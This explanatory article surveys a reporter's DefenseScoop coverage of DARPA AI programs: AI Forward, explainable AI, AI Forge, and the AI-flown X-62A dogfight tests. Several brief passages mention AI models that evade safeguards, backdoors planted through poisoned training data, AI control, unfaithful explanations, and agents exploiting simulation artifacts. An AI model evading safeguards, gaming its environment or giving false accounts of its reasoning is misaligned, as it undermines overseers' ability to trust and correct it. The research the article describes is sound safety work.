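# Brandi Vincent's Coverage of DARPA's AI Programs

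## Brandi Vincent, DefenseScoop and DARPA

Brandi Vincent is a senior reporter at DefenseScoop, a trade news outlet that covers technology in the US military. Her beat includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the armed forces. Trade outlets often publish the first accounts of such research that non-specialists can follow. In recent years DARPA has run three efforts to make artificial intelligence dependable enough for military use: research on AI that people can trust and whose reasoning they can check, test flights of a fighter jet under AI control, and a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

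Vincent's confirmed coverage of DARPA's AI programs consists of one article and one podcast interview, both from spring 2023 and both featuring the same official. That is less than her position might suggest, so it makes more sense to treat DefenseScoop's reporting on these programs as the outlet's work, with Vincent as one contributor.

### Career and beat

Vincent came to DefenseScoop from Nextgov, a news site about technology in the federal government, and had previously worked at Snapchat and NBC and on a documentary, according to her DefenseScoop staff page, *Brandi Vincent*. Many of her Nextgov stories covered civilian topics. Route Fifty's *Brandi Vincent*, an archive on a related site, lists stories on self-driving shuttles at Yellowstone, a weather-forecasting deal between Google and the federal ocean and atmosphere agency, and grants for police body cameras. Her military stories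 are mostly in another archive, Defense One's *Brandi Vincent*, and cover a delay to a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, an operating system meant to speed AI to the battlefield, and the opening of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon created to coordinate its AI work. She also produced Nextgov's podcast, *Critical Update*.

Vincent has won awards in both jobs. *Brandi Vincent*, an older biography on DefenseScoop's sister site CyberScoop, lists the 2020 Jesse H. Neal Award for Best News Coverage, from the trade association SIIA, and a 2021 Paul Miller Washington fellowship from the National Press Foundation. Her current DefenseScoop page adds Best New Journalist at the 2024 Defence Media Awards.

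DefenseScoop describes Brandi Vincent's beat as disruptive technologies and the policies around them, a broad area of which DARPA is a small part. Her stories listed in DefenseScoop's *Brandi Vincent* around August 2023 included the launch of Replicator, a Pentagon plan to counter China with autonomous systems; an Army algorithm that generates invitations for the selection of battalion commanders; and a wildfire on Maui that burned within three miles of a defense supercomputing center.

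### How DARPA works

Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said at a Washington think tank in March 2024 that DARPA dates from 1958 and has probably invested in AI since the early 1960s (transcript in CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*). He also said that about 70 percent of DARPA's programs used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form (Department of Defense, 2024). Most of those programs presumably use AI as a tool for some other end. A smaller group of more than 30 programs studies AI itself, on subjects that include explanation and assurance, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

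DARPA has no laboratories of its own. The leaders and program managers of its six technical offices plan and run what it calls a "constantly evolving portfolio" of research programs and challenges. A program manager takes a problem that looks hard but perhaps solvable and builds a program around it. The office then publishes a solicitation, a document that sets out what bidders should propose and how the agency will judge it. A current example in AI is *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*. Companies and universities bid, and the winners do the research under contract for a fixed period.

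The fighter program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), shows how DARPA divides up work. In November 2020, DARPA (2020) announced contracts for the dogfighting algorithms with Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI. Dynetics had a 16-month, $2.6 million second-phase contract to build an AI-driven system for managing a larger air battle, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA selects Dynetics for ACE programme*. Calspan received $14.1 million over four years to modify up to four L-39 jets for experiments, as Pat Host reported in *US DARPA awards Calspan contract for Air Combat Evolution*. A single program can therefore involve half a dozen or more organizations, each working on one part of the problem for a fixed term. When the contracts end, the work stops unless a military service or a company takes the results further.

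In May 2026, DARPA changed the name of Turek's office from the Information Innovation Office to the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026), which may confuse readers of older stories. The new name revives that of an office dating from the 1960s, which had a part in the origins of AI and computer networking. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) reports that under the second Trump administration, DARPA has added faster deployment of AI and robotics to its traditional long-range research.

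Outsiders see little of a DARPA program while it runs. The researchers work under contract to the agency, the tests often happen on military ranges, and some results are sensitive. University teams do publish papers, but these tend to come late and are written for specialists. The public usually first gets a press release, an interview with an official the agency made available, or a demonstration, and the agency largely decides what to show and when. In November 2025, for instance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth remotely controlled a helicopter from a touch screen at DARPA in Arlington, Virginia, and a Navy photographer took the picture that DefenseScoop later ran.

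### Assurance, agents and proof

AI assurance is the evidence and methods that justify confidence that an AI system will behave as required. Engineers do AI assurance when they test whether an AI pilot keeps a safe distance from the ground and record its failures.

A machine learning agent is software that has learned from data or simulated practice how to choose actions. One example is the software that steered ACE's test aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA.

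Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. An engineer might prove that a flight program never commands a descent below a set altitude, whatever sensor readings it receives.

When engineers can get such a proof, it is stronger evidence than testing because it covers every case within the specification, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. It is still limited to what was specified, so a proof about altitude doesn't show anything about missiles. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that DARPA has urged the military to use these techniques, called formal methods, more widely in its software. They are harder to apply to learned software. A Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) described the ACE team's work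 as "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy", so the team had to build its case for safety from training and tests.

Assurance also differs from trust, although officials often use the words together. DARPA's *ACE* program page sets out a plan to measure, calibrate and increase people's trust in combat autonomy. Calibration is important because a pilot who trusts a bad system is in more danger than one who distrusts a good one. Increasing trust is therefore an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

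### Releases and interviews

The April 2024 dogfighting story is a good example of reporting from a release. DefenseScoop published it the day DARPA issued *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), and most of the story's facts came from the government's written update and accompanying videos. A reader can easily compare the two texts to check whether the outlet copied the facts correctly, and can see that the government itself called the event a "first." Neither the reader nor the reporter can check the flights themselves, because both are working from what officials chose to publish.

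DefenseScoop's most valuable addition was to report that the department had not disclosed whether the AI or the human pilot won. Anyone who read only about a historic success might not have thought to ask.

Vincent interviewed Turek for *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* (2023), her DefenseScoop article on a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI. He answered questions at length and made admissions that press releases seldom contain. For example, he told Vincent that he had yet to see a successful version of the kind of AI that his office considered particularly important. Readers of such a story can check who made a statement, in what job and when, and can compare it with what the same person said elsewhere (the think-tank transcript from a year later is useful for this). They can't as easily tell what Vincent cut, or what she asked, since the article consists mostly of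 answers.

Vincent also interviewed only Turek for the article, so it is no more independent of DARPA than a press release. DARPA gave DefenseScoop an early preview of the initiative, and the timing suited the agency because Turek was due to discuss it on a conference panel the following week. The article is still a reliable record of what a senior DARPA official thought in March 2023, but it is weak evidence on whether he was right.

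Many trade stories mix the two methods. For its 2026 story on the renamed offices, DefenseScoop quoted DARPA's own podcast several times and then questioned a spokesperson. Some of the more practical news came from the spokesperson, who said that the transition was complete, that the agency expected no changes to its other technical offices in the near term, and that the renamed AI office would issue revised requirements for bidders within weeks. The story attributes each statement, so readers can tell what DARPA volunteered from what it said in reply to questions.

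### Vincent's confirmed DARPA stories on AI

- 31 March 2023, *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions' on the path to trustworthy AI*: the Turek interview. DefenseScoop's index of stories about Turek carries Vincent's byline for it.
- 14 April 2023, DefenseScoop's *The national security implications of AI chatbots*: a podcast episode in which Vincent talks to Turek about ChatGPT and national security. The index credits the episode to DefenseScoop staff, but the episode notes name Vincent as the interviewer.

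No Nextgov story belongs on the list so far. The Defense One and Route Fifty archives each show 20 of Vincent's titles, and none mentions DARPA. One story, about AI that matches texts to their authors, could be mistaken for DARPA coverage, but it concerns the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a separate agency that serves the intelligence services. Nextgov's *DARPA* page has several headlines on the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's software-security contest, but DARPA announced that contest in August 2023, when Vincent was already at DefenseScoop. These archives are partial, and she may well have written other DARPA stories.

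Jon Harper, Vincent's colleague at DefenseScoop, wrote the outlet's February 2023 story on the X-62A. The April 2024 dogfighting story and the May 2026 story on the renamed offices have no confirmed author, and both are credited to DefenseScoop.

### The beat in late 2026

Vincent's recent stories cover the Pentagon more as a buyer and user of AI than as a sponsor of research, but dependability is still a theme. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 8 October 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report a national security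 incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

The bill tries to get assurance through disclosure. The Pentagon would regularly receive evidence about models it did not design, though that evidence would come from the sellers. Vincent obtained emailed comments from both sponsors. Gillibrand warned about powerful AI deployed without "commonsense guardrails", while Banks wrote mainly about insider threats and adversaries who steal American technology.

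The same article gives the background to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Vincent has also followed. The two fell out in early 2026 over limits on how the military could use the company's Claude models. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (21 October 2026) covers a legal brief in which a bipartisan group of 17 warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

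A month later, she wrote again about the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose opening she had covered at Nextgov. It had become the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported that the office's redesigned website named only its two top officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and an anonymous source told her that the previous director had left that post. She also noted that the new term did not mark a technological milestone or change any existing regulation.

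Vincent (2026) based her 2 December story, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, on a one-page memo dated 30 November that DefenseScoop had obtained. Autonomous Warfare Command is a planned headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star commander. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating that commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work. Hegseth had named the project that is building the command after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, and Vincent added in brackets that France went on to win the war.

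## Research on trustworthy and explainable AI

DARPA calls AI trustworthy if it is reliable enough to depend on in critical military uses. One approach is explainable AI, whose outputs come with reasons that a user can understand and check. DARPA ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 and held workshops on trustworthy AI in 2023 under the name AI Forward. In 2026 it launched AI Forge, which will pay universities to study the most advanced commercial models. Vincent's March 2023 DefenseScoop interview with Matt Turek is about AI Forward. None of her confirmed stories covers the explainable AI program or AI Forge.

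### What Turek told Vincent

The interview took place four months after the release of ChatGPT, in the same week that more than 1,000 technologists and scientists called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. DARPA had conceived AI Forward before ChatGPT appeared, but Turek used the chatbot as his main example. He told DefenseScoop that such systems were impressive but not reliable enough for "life or death decision-making". He thought GPT-4 might suit some of the Pentagon's paperwork, such as summarizing documents.

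Turek wanted DARPA to pay for research that companies had little reason to do. *Pentagon seeking trustworthy, reliable AI* (Hersey, 2023) reports that he repeated the point at a conference the following week, describing a "misalignment" between the needs of defense and industry. He also told Luckenbaugh, in *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'*, that there was a "fundamental gap" between the two. Three outlets carried the argument that spring, but all of them got it from Turek. He explained it more fully at the CSIS event a year later, saying that a company looks for a quick business case and can choose where to use AI, while an adversary may force the military to use it in places it would not have chosen.

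### The three waves

DARPA sorts AI into three waves. First-wave systems follow rules that people wrote. For example, a program might flag every payment above a set limit. Second-wave systems use statistics to find patterns in data and then classify new cases or predict what comes next. A third-wave system would combine rules with statistics, respond to its surroundings and accurately explain its decisions in context.

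Turek put ChatGPT in the second wave, and his remarks at CSIS help to explain why. Engineers train large language models to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Some researchers believe that a model can become very good at this only by building an internal model of the world, and that more data and larger models will therefore eventually produce general intelligence. Turek called this a hypothesis and doubted that it guaranteed anything like human-level intelligence. In his view, fluent text is weak evidence that a system understands context.

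He told DefenseScoop that an AI system can misunderstand a goal because it lacks the context to tell which ways of achieving it will have side effects. For example, software told to shorten a convoy's journey might send the convoy through a crowded market.

The scheme is dated because it classifies systems mainly by how they work, and readers can now learn little from that about what the systems can do. AI agents built on language models make plans, operate other software and keep memories, and the research agenda in DARPA's *AI Forge* includes ways to check scientific models that are beginning to surpass human experts. Calling such models "second wave" doesn't settle the separate question of whether they understand context in Turek's sense.

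### The bridge comparison

In the best-known passage of the interview, Turek compares AI with bridges. A bridge engineer starts with the load and the span. She breaks the structure down into trusses (the article prints "trust work", presumably a mishearing of "truss work") and uses published standards to choose beams that can carry their share of the load without bending too far. Because she knows how the parts interact, she can calculate the strength of the whole bridge before it is built.

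Turek compared AI development to building a bridge, driving cars and trucks over it, and rebuilding it differently if it falls down. Developers repeat this until the bridge stays up, "and we call it good". This method gives them evidence about the traffic they tried, but much less about a heavier truck. He linked it to the then-fashionable phrase "emergent capabilities", where developers build a very large model and then try to find out what it can do.

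He wanted instead a theory of composition, which would let engineers divide an intelligent system into parts and know how the parts would work together. It would need a description of each part that held across a stated range of conditions, and rules for combining those descriptions. The rules are probably harder to develop. Suppose that a vehicle's detector identifies obstacles correctly in 99 percent of test scenes and that its route planner, given correct detections, chooses well 99 percent of the time. Together they should succeed in about 98 percent of cases (0.99 × 0.99). But the planner also determines which scenes the detector processes. If it sends the vehicle down shaded forest tracks, where the detector is right only 80 percent of the time, the combined figure falls to about 79 percent, although neither part has changed. A theory of composition would have to predict that fall,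 so that engineers would know which tests to run.

The comparison is fair as a complaint about the state of the field but weak in several places. A neural network has no obvious counterpart to beams. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate this with a formula that predicts rent from an apartment's area and number of bedrooms. The formula is easy to follow, but the pattern becomes much harder to see if the formula first turns those inputs into intermediate quantities and then computes the rent from them. A deep network may have millions of such quantities.

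A bridge designer can also put an upper limit on the load, but nobody can list everything users will ask of a chatbot or an enemy will do to a sensor. Turek himself said at CSIS that a carefully designed sticker might make an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus.

He also made AI development sound a little more haphazard than it was. Researchers had already found scaling laws, which predict how accurately a model will guess the next word as its size and training data grow, but not which abilities or failures will come with that accuracy. For some narrow tasks, DARPA had also applied formal verification, or mathematical proof, to learned software, including a system for avoiding other aircraft. Bridge building had its own period of trial and error. Wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had not understood how wind would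 act on such a light deck.

### What came of AI Forward

AI Forward had three research areas. Foundational theory was to establish what AI can do and the limits of a particular system. AI engineering was to make systems work predictably outside the laboratory. Human-AI teaming was to produce machines that people of varied backgrounds could easily work with and rightly trust. Turek mentioned new algorithms and new benchmarks as possible results, since tests designed for people may not be valid for software that works differently.

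DARPA held one workshop online on 13–16 June 2023 and another in Boston from 31 July to 2 August, according to CSIAC's *How do we build artificial intelligence and machine learning systems*. Kathleen Fisher, who then directed Turek's office, described both workshops in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). Government experts chose about 100 people for each, the most the facilitators thought they could manage, and the organizers turned away anyone who only wanted to watch. Participants began with sticky notes on a wall, narrowed some 800 ideas to 35, then wrote three-page papers and made ten-minute videos about them.

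The most popular technical themes were aligning AI with human intentions and values, describing those intentions and values formally, and detecting and resisting attempts to turn values into weapons. Composition, the subject of the bridge comparison, was one of many ideas raised. Another was to add friction to human-machine teams, so that people stop and think about an AI system's output and aren't lulled by its confident tone.

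Fisher said in October 2023 that the papers had helped DARPA choose topics for three AI Explorations, one more than planned. DARPA aims to start these short projects within three months of announcing them, and researchers then have 18 months to show whether an idea is feasible. Fisher did not name the three, so it is hard to trace any particular research result back to the workshops. She also expected program managers to draw on the remaining ideas.

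### The explainable AI program

DARPA had already spent four years on explainability, one part of the problem. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) dates the idea for the program to 2015 and the research to 2017–2021. Dave Gunning created the program, and Turek ran it for its last couple of years.

The best-performing machine learning systems often seemed the hardest to understand. DARPA wanted methods that kept that performance but let users see why a system had made a decision, when it was likely to fail and how it would behave next. The intended users were people such as intelligence analysts deciding whether to follow up an alert, not the engineers who built the software.

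Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three strategies:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize, or trains a second network to produce explanations of the first.
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow from the start, such as a list of rules or a map of causes and effects.
- Model induction treats the system as a black box. Researchers vary the inputs, observe the outputs and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

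Eleven teams developed such methods, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. It planned experiments to compare users who received full, partial or no explanations, with a conventional system as a baseline. The experiments would use measures including satisfaction, task performance and the accuracy of a user's mental model, meaning the user's understanding of how the system works.

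In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment of this type at Oregon State University with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a machine learning agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each target, then saw what the agent did. One of the four groups got no explanation, and the others got saliency maps, reward bars or both.

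Each reward bar showed one of the estimates the agent used to choose an action. For each possible action *a* in a situation *s*, the agent estimated the future score from six kinds of event, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. It added the six estimates, Q(s,a) = Σ Q<sub>c</sub>(s,a), where *c* is the kind of event, and chose the action with the highest total. To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its health, and measured how much the estimates changed. Brighter colors marked the properties that changed the estimates more.

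At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group with both aids scored significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005, so a difference this large would arise about once in 200 experiments if the explanations had no effect). When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a clear benefit (p = 0.012), but the evidence for the maps fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.086). How well participants predicted the agent's next move varied widely between decisions, and no group noticeably improved with practice. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the explanations helped people describe the agent than that they made people good at predicting its moves.

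The bars also revealed a flaw that the agent's play did not show. The agent appeared never to attack its own side if it had another choice, yet it often predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. The eight participants who noticed this had all seen the bars.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the output, whereas a plausible one only has to convince the person who hears it. The reward bars were faithful in a limited sense, because the software added up those six numbers to make its choice, but they did not explain why each number had the value it did.

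Druce and colleagues, who took part in the DARPA program, found that the obvious explanation of an AI agent's behavior can easily be wrong. They trained an agent to play Amidar, an old arcade game, and it seemed to dodge enemies skillfully. If it had turned west to avoid an enemy, as an observer would naturally say, removing that enemy should have changed the decision in a sensible way. But the team's explanation software produced nonsense, and after much debugging they began to suspect the agent itself. When they ran the game with fewer enemies, or none, the agent's score collapsed, because it had memorized good moves for familiar situations.

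The experiment also suggests that an explanation's faithfulness can be tested by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behavior changes as the explanation implies. The test is harder when the explanation refers to something other than the software's inputs. "It would have seen the pedestrian in brighter clothes" is about clothing, but a vision system receives pixels, and altering pixels is not the same as changing someone's coat. Some true explanations are also not worth giving. Druce and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The Queen of England could have watered them too, but only the gardener's failure seems worth mentioning, and programmers have no general method for automating that choice.

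Faithful explanations can still be useful. In the team's final study, people with some experience of the strategy game StarCraft II could hand part of a battle to an AI helper. They understood the helper better and performed better after seeing explanations of its past decisions. The team found no significant improvement without the explanations.

The program ended before ChatGPT was released, and its experiments with game-playing agents used software far simpler than today's models. Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent explanation on request. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek at CSIS, observed that such an explanation often bears no resemblance to the real cause of the answer. Turek agreed, and added that people also invent reasons after the fact. He said one lesson from the program was that users tend to trust a system too much if their early experiences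 with it go well, and too little if they go badly. A persuasive but false explanation could presumably also lead users to trust a system too much.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is also meant to address the gap between commercial and military needs that Turek described in 2023. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed the program together and work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In January 2026 they convened eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the main problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement of 1 June, presented 15 of these problems and invited universities to describe what they could contribute.

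In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, AI Forge's program manager, Marge (2026), says that universities will lead the research and the companies will supply computing power and credits for using their models. In the earlier AI Forward, Turek was looking for directions that might lead to a different kind of AI, whereas AI Forge concentrates on understanding and securing the kind that companies already sell. The companies have an interest in the outcome, since DARPA tells them on its program page, *AI Forge*, that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems".

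The published funding figures are for individual projects. DARPA's request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year, with several awards annually. The organizers limited first-round projects to $1.5 million each, including labor and overhead, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the program's website. In August 2026, the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

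The work on interpretability continues that of the explainable AI program. Many current methods identify features inside a model that correlate with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms cause the decision and how they will behave under stress. It also wants ways to trace failures that emerge only after a long series of actions, including when investigators can't look inside the model. The agency would like to automate explanation because experts can't examine every model by hand, but it warns that automation may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. It therefore asks for continuous checks on the explanations.

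Robustness is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. An attacker might plant a few manipulated files in a model's training data, creating a hidden weakness that appears only in certain circumstances. Developers can't realistically inspect a dataset the size of the internet, so DARPA is asking for training methods that limit the harm bad data can do, and for tests that reveal its effects even when nobody can find the data. Other projects would defend against AI systems that probe a target thousands of times a second, or keep a group of agents working after an enemy has taken over some of them. The program's third area, AI control, concerns ways to keep AI systems within the limits their operators set.

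By late October 2026, the organizers had replaced the 15 problems with nine and added a fourth area, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two problems in that area: how to verify scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise, and how to justify continuing to trust a system for a particular mission as conditions change.

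## AI-flown fighter tests

Years before AI Forge, DARPA had to justify trust in learned software when it began to let such software fly fighter jets. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which started in 2019, used dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other, to develop and test AI for air combat. The AI would handle the dogfight while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft. Dan Javorsek, then ACE's program manager, called this pilot a "battle manager" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

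### The 2020 trials

ACE began with a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, and eight teams built AI agents to fight in it. On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. The agent won 5–0, and Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) reports that the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's agent, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

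The simulation favored the AI in several ways. It gave the agent the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation at every moment, with no sensor error. A real pilot has to find the other aircraft and keep it in sight. The organizers tried to compensate by showing Banger similar information in a virtual-reality headset, but he had to read it while flying.

The gun was also unrealistic. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone extending from the agent's nose. The damage per second was (3000 − *d*)/2500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. Fortune (2020) compared the weapon to a laser beam. Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a turning target.

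A collision also posed no danger to Heron's agent, which flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of them. Air Force and Navy training rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid such head-on attacks. In combat, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

Javorsek told The Next Web (2020) that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact", and that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, had declared the tools ready for weapons designers to use in his speech opening the event. Javorsek's view fits the evidence better. The agents clearly outflew and outshot a skilled human under the rules of the simulation, but DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who ran the contest, conceded in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the wins involved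 "unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information".

### How an agent learns to dogfight

The strongest agents used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Lockheed's agent received a description of the fight 50 times per simulated second and chose settings for the throttle and control surfaces. The simulator calculated what happened next and returned a reward. Over many fights, training adjusted the agent's neural network to favor actions that had led to higher rewards.

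An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into that narrow cone, so at first it has almost nothing to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards, such as one for getting behind the opponent. They also started the agent on easy opponents and introduced harder ones as it improved, including earlier versions of itself.

They taught it to avoid the ground with a penalty. The simulated fights had a floor at 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost. At a height of *h* feet, the reward included the term

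−4 / (1 + e<sup>(h − 1300)/20</sup>)

The penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 at 1,200 feet. The agent could still fly lower if the expected gain outweighed the penalty. One early version flew below the floor in 5 of 300 evaluation fights. The version that Lockheed entered in the final did so in none of 300, which is encouraging, but it was tested against three opponents and the result does not prove that it would always stay above the floor.

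When the same team moved identical networks to a different type of graphics chip, the outputs differed by about a millionth. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places. If changing the chip can alter the outcome of a simulated fight, moving from a simulated aircraft to a real one can too.

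### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small-scale aircraft and then to L-39 training jets. It skipped the small-scale stage by using the X-62A, a two-seater that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Ryan Hefron, who had taken over as program manager, estimated in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved at least a year.

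The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 AI test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each supplied different agents. Harper's DefenseScoop story *AI agents take control of modified F-16 fighter jet* (2023) connected the flights with the military's interest in robotic wingmen. The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were still simulated. Hefron reported no major issues, though he said the flights had differed in some ways from the simulations.

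Those differences were useful for improving the simulator. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024), an Associated Press story, describes a cycle in which the software trains in a simulator and flies, and the flight data then goes back into the simulator for more training. If the real jet rolls a little more slowly than the simulated one, an agent trained in the simulator will start its turns too late. Engineers can compare the recorded roll with the predicted one, correct the simulator, retrain the agent and fly again. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until an aircraft flies.

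The cycle resembles the trial and error that Turek criticized in his bridge comparison, although most of its failures happen in software. The cycle also corrects the simulator mainly for the kinds of flying the team has tried.

ACE researchers also studied whether pilots trusted the AI to fight while they managed the wider battle. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their bodily reactions, which the researchers used as clues to that trust.

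### DefenseScoop's April 2024 story

In a 17 April 2024 story about the first dogfights between the X-62A and a crewed F-16, DefenseScoop reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. If AFRL counted flights the same way, more than half of the 21 took place in roughly the first two weeks.

The dogfights took place in September 2023. The team began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials did not specify whether that was each aircraft's speed or their closing speed. Closing speed is more likely, since Copp reported that the X-62A flew at just over 550 miles per hour on a later flight, and two jets flying head-on at about 600 would close at 1,200.

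On that reading, the aircraft were closing at 1,760 feet per second and would have covered the 2,000 feet between them in about 1.1 seconds if neither had turned away. If a safety pilot had taken 0.3 seconds to react, the gap would have shrunk by about 530 feet before the pilot touched the controls.

The winner was not disclosed, and the closest the story comes to a result is a remark that Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, made the previous December. He said DARPA had briefed him on tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not make clear whether he meant simulated or real flights. Copp wrote in May 2024 that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no scores.

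The testers cared less about the result than the press did. Gray said in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) that people who focused on the dogfighting were missing the point, because it was a problem chosen so the school could start testing AI in the air.

### Safety rules and safety pilots

The official update divided the rules the agents had to follow into safety and ethical requirements. The safety requirements covered collisions with the ground or other aircraft and "flight envelope protection", which keeps a jet within the speeds, angles and forces it can withstand. The ethical requirements were combat training rules, weapons engagement zones (the areas in which a weapon may be used) and clear avenues of fire, with nobody else in the way of a shot.

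These rules are narrower than the word "ethical" implies. A computer can check most of them from positions and angles, and they do not require an agent to decide whether an aircraft is a lawful target. That question hardly arose over Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the opponent was a known F-16.

The agents were not formally verified, so the team relied on training, tests, a gradual approach to riskier maneuvers and the pilots in the cockpit. According to The Debrief, the X-62A carried two pilots who monitored its systems, could switch between AI agents and could take control at any time. Kohler added that the pilots could disengage the AI without relying on it.

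Officials stressed that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of flights. Suppose that all 21 flights had passed without a takeover, and let *p* be the chance of one on any flight. The chance of 21 clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>21</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

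*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/21</sup> ≈ 0.13

Twenty-one flights without a takeover would therefore be consistent with a takeover rate as high as about 13 percent, or roughly one flight in eight. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a thousand, the team would have needed about 3,000 such flights.

The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the official statement covers only the dogfights. If those took up five flights, for example, the upper bound would be 45 percent. The calculation also assumes that every flight tested the same system, but several teams supplied agents, and the engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of flight-critical software per flight. A clean flight in December 2022 is therefore only indirect evidence about the software that flew the following September.

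The tests showed that learned software could fly a fighter through violent maneuvers close to another aircraft with people aboard as a safeguard, but they did not establish how often the software would go wrong without anyone aboard.

### Kendall on the human in the loop

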